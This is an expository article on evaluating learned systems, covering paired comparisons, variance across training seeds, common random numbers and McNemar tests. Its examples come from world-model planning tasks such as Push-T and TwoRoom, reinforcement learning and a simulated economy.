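# Paired comparisons and small replications in evaluating learned systems, and why a result can reverse between compute budgets

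## What a comparison of two learned systems measures

In a paired comparison, two learned systems attempt the same tasks or train from the same random seeds, so that the experimenter can compare their results directly. Researchers use these comparisons in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from reward by trial and error, and in planning with learned models. They often repeat them only a few times because training runs are expensive and slow. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules for choosing what a planner aims at on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a goal position. After 2 rounds of search, the planner reached 25.8% of goals with a learned rule and 8.6% with a rule that reuses recorded experience. After 10 rounds, it reached 48.4% with the learned rule and 69.5% with the recorded-experience rule.

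Both results can be correct, because they answer different questions. Stating the question exactly takes some vocabulary, and Push-T can supply most of it.

### Push-T, world models and search

To build a test on Push-T, the experimenter takes one frame of a recorded run as the start and a later frame as the goal image. In the figures above, the goal was 140 actions after the start. The system sees only images. It succeeds if, within 280 actions, the combined position error of agent and block drops below 20 simulator units and the block's angle comes within 20 degrees of the goal. Each attempt is called an episode. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) builds its tests the same way but varies the difficulty by setting goals 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps ahead.

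The planner depends on a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. An encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers, and a predictor takes those numbers and an action and outputs the numbers for the next moment. A program can therefore try out actions without performing them.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) searches for actions in rounds. It draws 300 random action sequences, uses the predictor to estimate where each would end, and scores each by the squared distance from that predicted end to a target. It keeps the best 30 and uses their average and spread to draw the next 300. After the last round, the system performs up to five actions, then plans again from the new image. CEM ranks the candidates only by this distance, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) stresses,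 so a new target can change the behaviour while the world model stays frozen. In the opening example, the learned target is a network's estimate of what a good route looks like five steps on. The other target is a real frame, five steps into a recorded route that starts and ends in similar places.

### The quantity behind the sign

Let $Y_A(g,s,b)$ be the score of method A on goal $g$, after training with seed $s$ and under budget $b$: 1 for success, 0 for failure. The comparison estimates

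$$\Delta(b)=\mathbb{E}_{g,s}\big[\,Y_A(g,s,b)-Y_B(g,s,b)\,\big],$$

the average difference over a stated population of goals and training seeds, at a stated budget. If $\Delta$ is positive, A is better there. For the learned target minus the recorded one, the Push-T estimate is +17.2 percentage points at 2 rounds and −21.1 at 10. These are estimates of two different quantities, $\Delta(2)$ and $\Delta(10)$, and no law requires them to share a sign.

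The training seed $s$ is the number that fixes the random choices in one training run, and a checkpoint is the trained system that the run produces, saved with its weights. Without an average over $s$, a comparison measures particular checkpoints rather than the algorithms that produced them. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares one trained agent to a single laboratory rat, and the algorithm with its settings to the subspecies. A result for one rat may not hold for the subspecies, and the same is true of an agent and its algorithm. The Push-T figures average over 128 goals but use only one frozen world model, so strictly they describe targets for that model.

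*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) shows how misleading a result from one checkpoint can be. Singh retrained LeWorldModel, a compact world model with publicly released weights, on TwoRoom, where an agent must reach a goal in one of two rooms joined by a door. In a test fixed in advance, with 110 pairs of goals matched for distance, the planner did 39.1 points better on goals in its own room than on goals in the other. Correcting the scale of the actions shrank that gap to 12.7 points on the same checkpoint. On a checkpoint from a corrected training pipeline, the gap was −6.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. Overall success had also fallen to 17.7% on that checkpoint, which could hide a real gap, but the original 39-point gap was clearly not a property of the method.

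### Success rates and their uncertainty

Singh also ran two checkpoints on the same 50 easier TwoRoom episodes. The released weights reached the goal in 42 (84%), and the retrained weights reached it in 47 (94%).

The standard error measures how far such a rate would typically fall from its true value on 50 fresh goals. For success rate $p$ over $n$ independent episodes it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which gives 5.2 points for the released weights. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the measured rate. This approximation is poor near 0 or 100%, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, prefers alternatives such as Wilson's formula, which gives an interval of 71.5% to 91.7% for the released weights. The "95%" means that over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true rate.

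If the two checkpoints had faced separate goals, the standard error of the 10-point difference would be about 6.2 points, and the interval would run from about −2 to +22. The data are therefore consistent with a large advantage or none. Sharing the goals, as Singh's checkpoints did, can reduce the standard error.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if there were no true difference. Singh's checkpoints disagreed on five episodes, and the retrained one won all five. If each disagreement were a fair coin toss, one checkpoint or the other would win all five with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, just above the customary cut-off of 0.05. This p-value is not the probability that the checkpoints are equally good, and it does not indicate what a fresh training run would produce.

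### Training seeds and test episodes

Patterson and colleagues give two reasons why repeated runs of the same system differ. Neural networks start from random weights, and a reinforcement learner generates its own data. Its early actions determine what it sees and therefore what it learns next, so small differences can grow. Over 1,000 runs of DQN, a standard algorithm, on a task called Mountain Car, most agents finished with a return near −450 and some near −250. Hardly any matched the average of about −425. On another task, about one run in twenty went badly wrong. A set of ten runs would include no such failures about 60% of the time.

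Test episodes are a separate source of variation. Some goals are harder than others, and a planner that samples at random may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with the same weights.

Both kinds of variation appear with a real robot arm in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026). Four copies of SmolVLA, a small robot-control model, were trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds. In 10 episodes each, they succeeded 1, 3, 4 and 7 times. Ten episodes is very few, but the arm never started moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of the episodes, a difference that luck in testing hardly explains (p = 0.001). The likely reason is that the demonstrations begin with an idle stretch, which some copies learned more strongly than others.

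Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, put the two kinds of variation into one formula. With $n_s$ training seeds, a fixed set of $n_m$ test maps and $n_r$ replays of each map, the variance of a method's average score (the square of its standard error) is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s n_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r}.$$

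The second term covers maps that suit one trained system and not another. More maps and more replays shrink the second and third terms, but only more training seeds shrink the first.

For a robot task called Cube, *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports a variance between seeds of 0.0043, averaged over four algorithms, and calls seed variance small. Its square root is a standard deviation of 6.6 points, which is larger than many of the gaps researchers want to detect. Suppose that training accounts for all of this variance and that a method averages 80% success. Testing one checkpoint on 1,000 episodes estimates that checkpoint's success rate with a standard error of 1.3 points. As an estimate of the method's average, the same result has a standard error of 6.7 points, and running a million episodes on that checkpoint would only reduce it to 6.6. Testing ten checkpoints on 100 episodes each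 uses the same 1,000 episodes and gives a standard error of 2.4 points.

Worse, the experimenter with one checkpoint cannot even estimate the 6.6, because running that checkpoint for 1,000 episodes doesn't show how another training run would turn out.

The reverse mistake is to count extra checkpoints as extra goals. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) avoids it by testing models from three initialisations on the same 256 episodes and averaging the three results within each episode before computing intervals, so the sample size stays at 256.

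How much seeds matter has to be measured case by case. In *Zhengrong* (2026), two training seeds of a world model ended within about a point of each other on three of four tasks, and on one of those three both solved 283 of 300 episodes. Two seeds can agree by chance, so this is modest evidence of stability, but it is a reason not to assume that every method varies widely between seeds. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) warns that variation between seeds can also be low because a method fails everywhere.

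### Kinds of budget

"The same compute" can mean several things, and a comparison usually holds only one of them fixed.

- Training steps are the interactions with the environment, or the passes over stored data, that a learner gets. Counting episodes instead can distort the picture: Patterson and colleagues imagine one learner that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and another that finds the goal in 100.
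- Tuning trials are the settings, such as learning rates, that the researcher tries for each method. A method with more trials has more chances of a lucky high score.
- Action sequences scored are the candidates a planner evaluates before it acts. In the Push-T example CEM scores 602 per decision at 2 rounds and 3,002 at 10.
- Environment steps allowed are the actions a system may take before the episode counts as a failure, 280 in that example.
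- Tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads or writes, are the usual measure for systems built on one.

Fixing one budget does not fix the others. Liu and colleagues used 30 rounds per decision with both Push-T targets, but the system still made about 375,000 predictions per episode with the learned target and about 326,000 with the recorded one, because an episode ends as soon as the system succeeds.

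### Three causes of a flipped sign

When one comparison puts system A ahead and another puts system B ahead, the cause may be chance, a true reversal, or a change in what the experimenters measured. Testing each explanation requires different evidence.

Chance can reverse a result even when the systems and test conditions stay the same. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, trained a Push-T world model for four more epochs and found that success changed by +2.00, 0.00 and −1.33 points under three training seeds. The signs of these changes are uninformative because each evaluation used 50 trajectories, too few to detect differences much below 4 to 7 points. Changing only the evaluation seed moved the success of an unchanged checkpoint by as much as 26 points. Using few training seeds can also leave a comparison unresolved. In *CRAX*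 (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the methods were trained with 3 seeds, and their confidence bands overlapped too much through most of training to establish their order. If a reversal disappears when the comparison is repeated with new goals and seeds under the same settings, that is evidence that it was due to chance.

In a true reversal, A is better in one slice of the evaluation (one budget, or one level of difficulty) and B is better in another. The evidence for one is that each system keeps its lead when the comparison is repeated in the slice where it led, with everything else held fixed. The Push-T result is a good candidate because only the number of rounds changed. A lead that shrinks from one slice to the next without changing the ranking is an interaction but not a reversal.

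A changed measurement is easy to mistake for a reversal, because the numbers may be precise and repeatable. The LeWorldModel paper and its released code specify different TwoRoom tests. The paper's appendix places the goal 100 steps ahead and allows 150 steps, while the code places it 25 steps ahead and allows 50. Singh tested the released weights both ways and got 14% with the appendix's settings and 84% with the code's. The published figure is about 87%. Singh's retrained checkpoint scored 26% with the appendix's settings and 94% with the code's, so compared with the published figure it would appear about 61 points worse or 7 points better, depending on the settings. It scored higher than the released weights under both settings, by 12 and 10 points respectively, but 50 episodes are too few to make either lead secure.

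The measurement can change even when the label stays the same. Maes and colleagues count at least five recent projects that wrote their own version of CEM, some closer to the original than others. Running one frozen checkpoint through both evaluation set-ups tests for such a change. If its score differs by more than the noise, the set-ups are measuring different things.

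## Pairing seeds and goals, and when it reduces noise

Singh's two TwoRoom checkpoints differed by 10 points in success rate over 50 episodes. Because both faced the same goals, the standard error of that difference is about 4.2 points instead of 6.2, with no extra episodes. The error is smaller because the checkpoints agreed on 45 of the goals. Whether easy or hard, those goals affected both success rates equally and cancelled out in the difference.

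### The variance of a paired difference

Let A and B attempt the same $n$ goals, and let $D_i$ be A's score minus B's on goal $i$. The average of these differences has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D)=\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n},$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the two systems' scores from goal to goal, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those scores. If A and B attempt separate sets of $n$ goals, the scores are uncorrelated and the last term is zero. A positive correlation therefore makes the paired comparison more precise, and a negative one makes it less precise. When the two standard deviations are similar, pairing multiplies the variance by about $1-\rho$.

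Suppose that A succeeds on 56% of goals and B on 50%, and that the goals divide as follows.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 43% | 13% | 56% |
| A fails | 7% | 37% | 44% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With separate goals, the variance per pair of episodes is 0.56 × 0.44 + 0.50 × 0.50, or about 0.496. With shared goals, the covariance is 0.43 − 0.56 × 0.50 = 0.15, a correlation of about 0.60. Subtracting twice the covariance reduces the variance to about 0.196.

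The variance is quicker to compute when each outcome is a success or a failure. The difference is +1 on 13% of goals, −1 on 7% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.13 + 0.07 − 0.06², again 0.196. Apart from the small squared term, the variance is the share of discordant pairs, the goals on which one system succeeds and the other fails.

Over 400 goals, A's 6-point lead has a standard error of 2.2 points with shared goals, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 10.3. With separate goals, the standard error is 3.5 points and the interval is about −0.9 to 12.9. Each system would need about 1,010 separate goals to match the precision of pairing, so pairing requires about 60% fewer episodes. The analysis must also use the pairs, either through the differences or through a test for paired outcomes, because the formula for separate goals would give the wider interval even when the goals are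 shared.

A and B disagree on a fifth of the goals. If they succeeded and failed independently at these rates, they would disagree on half, and pairing would not reduce the variance. If A solved every goal that B solves, they would disagree on only 6%, and the variance would drop to 0.056, the lowest possible value for these success rates.

The same formula covers paired seeds, with $n$ counting seeds, but it does not account for the extra uncertainty from estimating the variance with $n$ differences instead of $2n$ separate scores. The interval must be wider to allow for this, which matters when there are very few seeds. With three seeds, a 95% interval extends 4.3 estimated standard errors on either side, against 2.8 for an unpaired comparison. By a rough calculation, pairing three seeds narrows the interval on average only if the correlation is somewhat above 0.5. With five seeds the threshold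 is about 0.3, and with hundreds of goals the extra widening is negligible.

### Common random numbers

Simulation researchers apply the same idea to every random input by feeding the same draws to both alternatives, a technique called common random numbers. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, give conditions that guarantee it helps. One of their examples compares two single-server queues whose servers differ in speed. If both queues receive the same arrivals and the same draws for service times, a customer who takes a long time to serve delays everyone behind them in both queues. In general, if raising any one random input never moves the two outputs in opposite directions, the outputs cannot be negatively correlated, so sharing the draws cannot raise the variance of their difference.

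That guarantee does not apply to two learned planners. A patch of low friction may make the block slide to the goal under one planner and past it under the other. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* (1979) reports experiments in which shared draws produced a negative correlation and increased the variance even in an ordinary inventory model.

An experimenter can test two learned systems on the same start states and goals, which are the easiest things to share because the test program only has to save a list of them. The systems can also share environment noise, such as random friction, sensor error and, for software agents, random tool failures. A planner such as CEM draws random action sequences, and two planners can start from the same ones. In training, two methods can share the order in which stored data arrive and the initial weights, at least for the parts of the network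 that have the same shape.

### Why one global seed often pairs nothing

Experimenters usually share all of this by setting one seed at the top of the program and running both systems with it. Patterson and colleagues give an example where this fails. An experimenter tests whether an extra network output, trained to predict the next state, changes what an agent learns in Puddle World, a small navigation task. Both versions run with seed 0. The version with the extra output has more weights to initialise, so it uses more random numbers before the task begins. When the program then picks a random starting position, the two generators are at different points in their sequences, so the agents start in different positions and go on to receive quite different rewards. The averages over many seeds are still valid, but sharing the seed has not cancelled any noise.

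Comparisons of search budgets have the same problem. CEM draws five times as many action sequences before its first action with 10 rounds as with 2. If the environment's noise comes from the same random number generator, the two runs have different noise from the first step.

In the Puddle World example, the solution is to give the agent and the environment separate generators, so that the larger network's extra draws don't change the starting position. Separate streams are often enough, but a number within a stream can still be used for different purposes in different runs. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, illustrate this with a simulated infection. The program uses the first random number to decide whether person 1 falls ill. If so, it uses the second for the incubation time and the third to decide whether person 2 falls ill. If a vaccine protects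 person 1, the program skips the incubation draw and uses the second number for person 2 instead. Person 2 may then fall ill in one run and not in the other, although nothing about person 2 has changed. Such mismatches can even make the correlation negative.

Buffalo and colleagues avoid the slip by computing each draw directly from the seed and a label for the event:

$$U_e = g(\text{seed},\ \text{event label}).$$

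The function $g$ scrambles its inputs into a number that behaves like a random draw, and the same inputs always give the same number. Person 2's infection draw has its own label, so the program's earlier draws no longer affect it. For a robot task, the label might contain the episode, the kind of noise and the time step. For CEM, it might contain the episode, the decision and the round, so that a 10-round planner begins its first decision with the same random draws as a 2-round planner.

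The experimenter still has to decide which events count as the same in both runs. In one of Buffalo and colleagues' examples, a patient has an appointment at a clinic, and a different health worker is on duty in the second run. The random draw for infection stays the same if the modeller attaches it to the appointment, but changes if it is attached to the pair of people. Similarly, someone running a robot experiment could attach a gripper slip to the 40th time step or to the third grasp attempt. The label should not include anything that merely reflects how the run has gone so far, or the two runs will again get different draws for the same event.

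A placebo test can expose a broken pairing. The experimenter runs one system twice with the same seed, but the second run also draws a random number that the program never uses. If the outcomes differ, the two runs are not using the same random numbers for the same purposes. Matching outcomes are evidence that the draws are aligned, but they do not prove that every draw is.

### What survives once the systems diverge

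Even with perfectly aligned random draws, two systems' trajectories diverge at their first different action. The same random push then hits the block in two different positions, and its effects may not be similar.

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, measured how quickly the benefit fades in epidemic models. They compared runs that shared only a global seed with runs that matched every draw by decision, person and time step. In a simulation of a circumcision programme against HIV, matching the draws reduced the number of runs needed to estimate infections averted to a given precision 24-fold over 5 years, 2.3-fold over 20 years and 1.4-fold over 50 years. In many individual runs that shared only the global seed, continuing the programme wrongly appeared to cause infections.

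The benefit also shrank as the two alternatives became less alike. In a model of a treatment to prevent severe bleeding after childbirth, matched draws gave a 38-fold saving when 10% of women received the treatment and a 3-fold saving when 90% did. If planners behave similarly, shared noise will help most in short episodes and in comparisons between close variants of one system.

Shared goals hold up better than shared noise. Let $p_A(g)$ be the probability that A solves goal $g$, averaged over its own sampling and any noise, and let $p_B(g)$ be the same for B. If that remaining randomness is separate for the two systems, then

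$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_A,Y_B)=\mathrm{Cov}_g\big(p_A(g),\,p_B(g)\big).$$

Even if the trajectories differ from the first step, the scores will still be correlated if goals that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. Pairing does not reduce noise if all goals are equally hard for either system, or if the two systems have unrelated weaknesses.

Training is more sensitive to small changes. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness fixed, but slightly changed one copy's weights. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to lead the copies to different solutions, meaning that a blend of their weights performed worse than either copy. The same change later in training had much less effect, and pre-trained networks were far more stable than freshly initialised ones.

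Using two different training methods will usually disturb a run more than changing one weight does, so shared initial weights are unlikely to keep runs trained from scratch similar. But Kwok and colleagues compared the networks' weights and internal activity. They did not measure the correlation between paired runs' final scores across seeds, which the variance formula uses. Two networks trained with the same seed can reach different solutions and still both score well or both score badly.

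### Paired training seeds in a simulated economy

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured that correlation in TaxAI, a simulated economy in which a government and 100 households all learn by reinforcement. One version of the government could set taxes and spending, and the other could also pay every household a basic income. Sharma trained both versions with the same 22 seeds (44 runs) for each of three government objectives: higher GDP, lower inequality, and a mixture of the two.

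The final outcomes were strongly correlated across seeds. For GDP per person, the correlations were between 0.92 and 0.99. For the Gini coefficient of wealth, a standard measure of inequality, they were 0.68 under the GDP objective, 0.91 under the inequality objective and 0.96 under the mixture. Forty-four paired runs are as informative about the difference as nearly 1,200 independent runs when the correlation is 0.96, and as about 140 when it is 0.68.

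Under the mixed objective, the basic income lowered the wealth Gini by an estimated 0.039. The paired 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, and the interval that ignored the pairing ran from −0.097 to +0.018. For GDP, pairing made the interval ten times narrower. Sharma computed both kinds of interval from the same runs and changed only the treatment of the pairing, so their centres are the same. Some effects remain uncertain even with pairing. Sharma credits the basic income with reducing income inequality under the inequality objective, but the estimate there is +0.002, with a paired interval from −0.021 to +0.026.

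Sharma explains the high correlations by arguing that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes learning settles into, and that adding a basic income then adjusts the policy within that regime. The gaps between runs fit this explanation. Under the mixed objective, the typical gap in GDP between two runs with the same seed was about 6% of the variation across seeds. For wealth inequality it was about half, so the seed determined much less of that outcome.

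Pairing suits this comparison because the two versions use the same learning algorithm and settings, and differ only by one extra policy lever. Two unrelated algorithms might use their random draws for different purposes, which could leave their scores nearly uncorrelated. Sharma tested one simulator and one kind of change, so the results show that paired training seeds can help a great deal, but not how much they would help elsewhere.

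### Less noise in the difference, more in the update

Some experimenters also pair runs during training. In group-relative reinforcement learning, a language model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Luck affects those scores because a tool may fail or a grader may mark a correct result wrong. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) gave all eight attempts in a group the same schedule of faults to equalize their luck. The label for each random draw combined the tool, the record it acted on and the number of earlier such calls. It left out free text, so rewording a request could not change whether the tool failed.

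Call the part of the reward variance that the schedule explains $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$ and the rest $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$. The difference between two attempts has variance $2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}}+\sigma^2_{\text{pol}})$ with separate schedules and $2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ with a shared one. Sharing therefore removes the fraction

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}+\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}},$$

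which Sakib calls the luck share. In the experiments with tool faults it was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 afterwards.

The training update depends on more than these differences. Each attempt $i$ has a vector $S_i$, the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that attempt more likely. The update multiplies each vector by how far the attempt's reward exceeded the group's average, and then averages the results. Suppose that a grader sometimes marks a true success as a failure, but never the reverse. Sakib proves that sharing the grader's errors across a group of $G$ attempts makes the update less noisy exactly when

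$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_c\rVert^2 \;<\; \frac{1}{G^2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i r_i\,\lVert S_i-\bar S\rVert^2 .$$

Here $g_c$ is the update that an error-free grader would produce, $r_i$ is 1 for a true success and 0 otherwise, and $\bar S$ is the average of the vectors. The left side is the size of the error-free update, and the right side is the spread of the successful attempts' directions. A shared error removes the whole group's update, while separate errors each distort it slightly. Sharing helps when the successful attempts point in very different directions, because the distortions then do more harm than losing the whole update, and it hurts when they point the same way.

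Sakib's counterexample is a choice between two equally likely actions, one of which earns a reward. The group has eight attempts, and the grader misses 10% of successes. Sharing the errors lowers the variance of the difference between two attempts from 0.495 to 0.450, a 9% reduction, but raises the variance of the update from 0.0026 to 0.0058, a 2.2-fold increase. Someone who checked only the differences would conclude that pairing had helped.

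The condition held with a real model. Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office, using three seeds for each design. At all eight checkpoints examined, sharing reduced the noise in the update, by 21 to 30% for grader errors and 40 to 63% for tool faults. The effect on learning was less clear. With tool faults, final success averaged 66.8% with shared schedules and 61.8% with separate ones, and it was higher with sharing on all three seeds. But Sakib's preregistered criterion required a gain over the whole learning curve on every seed, and one seed showed a tiny loss. With grader errors, the average difference in the learning curve was close to zero. Three seeds are too few to rule out a useful benefit in either case.

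Sharing a schedule across attempts also makes an estimate of the model's average reward less precise. With a luck share of 0.35, eight attempts under one schedule estimate that average only about as precisely as 2.3 attempts under separate schedules. An experimenter comparing A with B should therefore share the noise between A and B on each goal and draw new noise for the next goal.

### Measuring the correlation in a pilot

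The benefit of pairing depends on a correlation that nobody knows in advance, so it makes sense to measure it in a small pilot. *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* (1975) proposes starting with pilot runs of both systems to estimate which sampling design gives the smallest variance.

For paired goals, the experimenter runs both systems on perhaps 50 shared goals and fills in the two-by-two table. The share of discordant pairs can then be set against the share that independence would produce, which is

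$$p_A(1-p_B)+p_B(1-p_A).$$

In the running example, 50 goals would yield about 10 discordant pairs (usually between 4 and 16), compared with the 25 expected under independence. The pilot would show clearly that pairing helps, but how much it helps would remain uncertain.

A pilot of paired seeds is much less informative about the correlation. If five seeds give a correlation of 0.9, the usual approximate 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.1 to 0.99. Even with Sharma's 22 seeds, the interval for the lowest estimate, 0.68, runs from about 0.36 to 0.86. An experimenter with only a few training runs can share seeds in case it helps, but should not assume a particular correlation when choosing the number of runs.

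Sakib used a different pilot to measure the luck share, the proportion of variation that comes from environment noise. One model attempted each of 16 tasks under eight noise schedules, eight times per schedule. If scores differ much more between schedules than within them, the luck share is high and shared noise is worth using. The first version of the simulator gave a luck share of only 0.03. This exposed defects, including a labelling scheme that tied each fault to a call's position in the sequence. Sakib changed the labels, the fault types and several tasks before the main experiment. A low luck share in a pilot may therefore mean that the environment has little noise, or that runs on the same schedule are not getting the same noise at corresponding calls.

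### Why pairing does not replace training seeds

Sharing goals reduces the noise that comes from the goals, but not the noise that comes from training seeds. Suppose that A and B in the running example are single checkpoints, and that training seeds move each method's success rate by a standard deviation of 6.6 points, the figure for the Cube task. The 6-point lead over 400 separate goals per system then estimates the difference between the two *methods* with a standard error of 10.0 points. Sharing the goals reduces that error only to 9.6 points. Training ten checkpoints of each method and testing them all on the 400 shared goals would reduce it to 3.7 points or less.

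Sharing training seeds reduces noise only to the extent that the final scores are correlated. With one pair of checkpoints, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the part of the standard error that comes from training from 9.3 to 6.6 points, which is still larger than the lead. One pair is also too few to estimate the correlation.

A shared seed may not reproduce a run on different hardware. When Sakib repeated one training run with the same seed on another type of accelerator, its learning-curve score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.902 instead of 0.852. That difference of 0.050 is much larger than the average difference between shared and separate schedules in the same setting, which was 0.003.

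Whatever A and B share within a pair should change from one pair to the next. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argue that strong evidence for one algorithm over another needs repeated trials that vary the data sample, the initial weights and the choice of hyperparameters. In their analysis, varying more of these brought a low-compute estimate closer to the ideal one, which takes 51 times as much compute. Twenty pairs that all start from the same initial weights would give a narrow interval, but it would apply only when the methods start from those weights.

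## Testing a difference on paired outcomes

Singh tested three checkpoints on the same 50 TwoRoom goals. The retrained checkpoint reached 94% of them, the released weights 84%, and an earlier checkpoint, trained before the corrections to the pipeline, 78% (39 goals). The retrained checkpoint leads the released weights by 10 points and the earlier checkpoint by 16. The success rates do not show whether 50 goals are enough to support either lead, because that depends on how often each checkpoint in a pair succeeded where the other failed.

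### The exact McNemar test

For the 16-point lead, the goals divide as follows.

| | Earlier checkpoint succeeds | Earlier checkpoint fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained checkpoint succeeds | 36 | 11 | 47 |
| Retrained checkpoint fails | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 39 | 11 | 50 |

Let $a$ be the number of goals that both systems solve, $b$ the number that only A solves, $c$ the number that only B solves, and $d$ the number that neither solves. Over $N$ goals, A's success rate is $(a+b)/N$ and B's is $(a+c)/N$, so the difference is $(b-c)/N$. If the true success rates are equal, a randomly drawn goal is as likely to be one that only A solves as one that only B solves. Each discordant pair is then a fair coin toss. Quinn McNemar, a psychologist, published a test based on this fact in 1947. Its exact two-sided p-value, which counts lopsided results in either direction, is

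$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

The retrained checkpoint won 11 of the 14 discordant pairs against the earlier one. Fourteen coin tosses have 16,384 possible outcomes, and 1 + 14 + 91 + 364 = 470 of them have three heads or fewer. Doubling this to include three tails or fewer gives 940/16,384, or p = 0.0574. The same calculation gave p = 0.0625 for the 5–0 split against the released weights. Neither the 16-point lead in the first comparison nor the 10-point lead in the second, which had no losses, is significant at the 5% level.

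*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a statistics textbook, shows in its derivation that the goals on which the systems agree have no effect on the p-value. A 5–0 split gives a p-value of 0.0625 whether the experimenter ran 50 goals, where the lead is 10 percentage points, or 5,000, where it is 0.1. The exact test needs at least six discordant pairs (goals on which the systems disagree) to reach the 5% level, since a 6–0 split gives 0.031.

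The released weights missed eight goals, including all three that the retrained checkpoint missed. Singh takes this overlap as further support for a real difference, but the p-value already accounts for it, because the overlap is why the split is 5–0.

### Exact, mid-p and chi-square versions

With 14 discordant pairs, an 11–3 split has an exact p-value of 0.057 and a 12–2 split has 0.013. No split falls between them, so an experimenter using a 5% cut-off rejects equality only at 12–2 or beyond. When the systems are equally good, this false alarm happens 1.3% of the time instead of 5%, but the stricter threshold also makes the test miss more real differences.

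The mid-p version reduces this problem by counting only half the probability of the observed split, plus all the probability of more extreme ones. To compute it, the experimenter subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact p-value. For an 11–3 split, that gives 0.0574 − 0.0222 = 0.035.

The chi-square version approximates the coin-toss calculation by comparing $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ to the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Some experimenters apply a continuity correction, which replaces the numerator with $(|b-c|-1)^2$ and makes the p-value larger.

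| Version | 5 wins to 0 | 11 wins to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0625 | 0.0574 |
| Mid-p | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| Chi-square, uncorrected | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Chi-square, corrected | 0.074 | 0.061 |

Both of Singh's comparisons are significant at the 5% level under two versions of the test but not under the other two. An experimenter who tries all four and reports the smallest p-value will get too many false positives, so they must choose a version before seeing the results.

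Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the false-alarm rates and power of these versions and concluded that the mid-p and chi-square tests are better than the exact one. *TRIAGE*, a review of evaluation methods for clinical AI, also says mid-p is often preferred in small to moderate samples. A calculation for 50 goals shows why. If two equally good systems disagree on a tenth of goals on average, the exact test gives a false alarm in about 0.9% of comparisons, the mid-p test in 2.5% and the uncorrected chi-square test in 4.7%. The chi-square rate is close to the usual 5% limit, but a 4–0 split is significant under that test (p = 0.046), even though a fair coin produces a split that one-sided one time in eight. Mid-p seems the best default for a small comparison. The exact test suits an experimenter who wants a guaranteed limit on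 false alarms.

The choice between the corrected chi-square test and the exact test hardly matters when there are many pairs and the split is lopsided. Singh ran the released weights twice on the same 50 recorded episodes, once with the goal 25 frames ahead and once with the recorded run's own target as the goal. In 39 episodes the planner succeeded only with the nearer goal, and in one it succeeded only with the recorded target. Singh's corrected chi-square value is 34.2 (p < 10⁻⁸), and the exact p-value is below 10⁻¹⁰.

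### An interval for the paired difference

A confidence interval shows how large the difference might be, which a p-value does not. For the 10-point lead, the simplest 95% interval uses the paired variance from the previous section and runs from 1.7 to 18.3 points. This interval relies on a normal approximation, which is poor with only five discordant pairs.

Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026), in *When One Step Is Enough*, use a method by the statistician Robert Newcombe that works better with small counts. It starts from the Wilson interval for each system's success rate, $[l_A,u_A]$ and $[l_B,u_B]$, and combines them as

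$$L=(p_A-p_B)-\sqrt{(p_A-l_A)^2-2\hat\phi(p_A-l_A)(u_B-p_B)+(u_B-p_B)^2},$$

$$U=(p_A-p_B)+\sqrt{(u_A-p_A)^2-2\hat\phi(u_A-p_A)(p_B-l_B)+(p_B-l_B)^2}.$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the correlation between the two systems' outcomes. When $ad-bc$ is positive, the method first subtracts $N/2$ from it, stopping at zero, so as not to overstate the benefit of pairing:

$$\hat\phi=\frac{\max(ad-bc-N/2,\;0)}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

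When $ad-bc$ is negative, the numerator is simply $ad-bc$.

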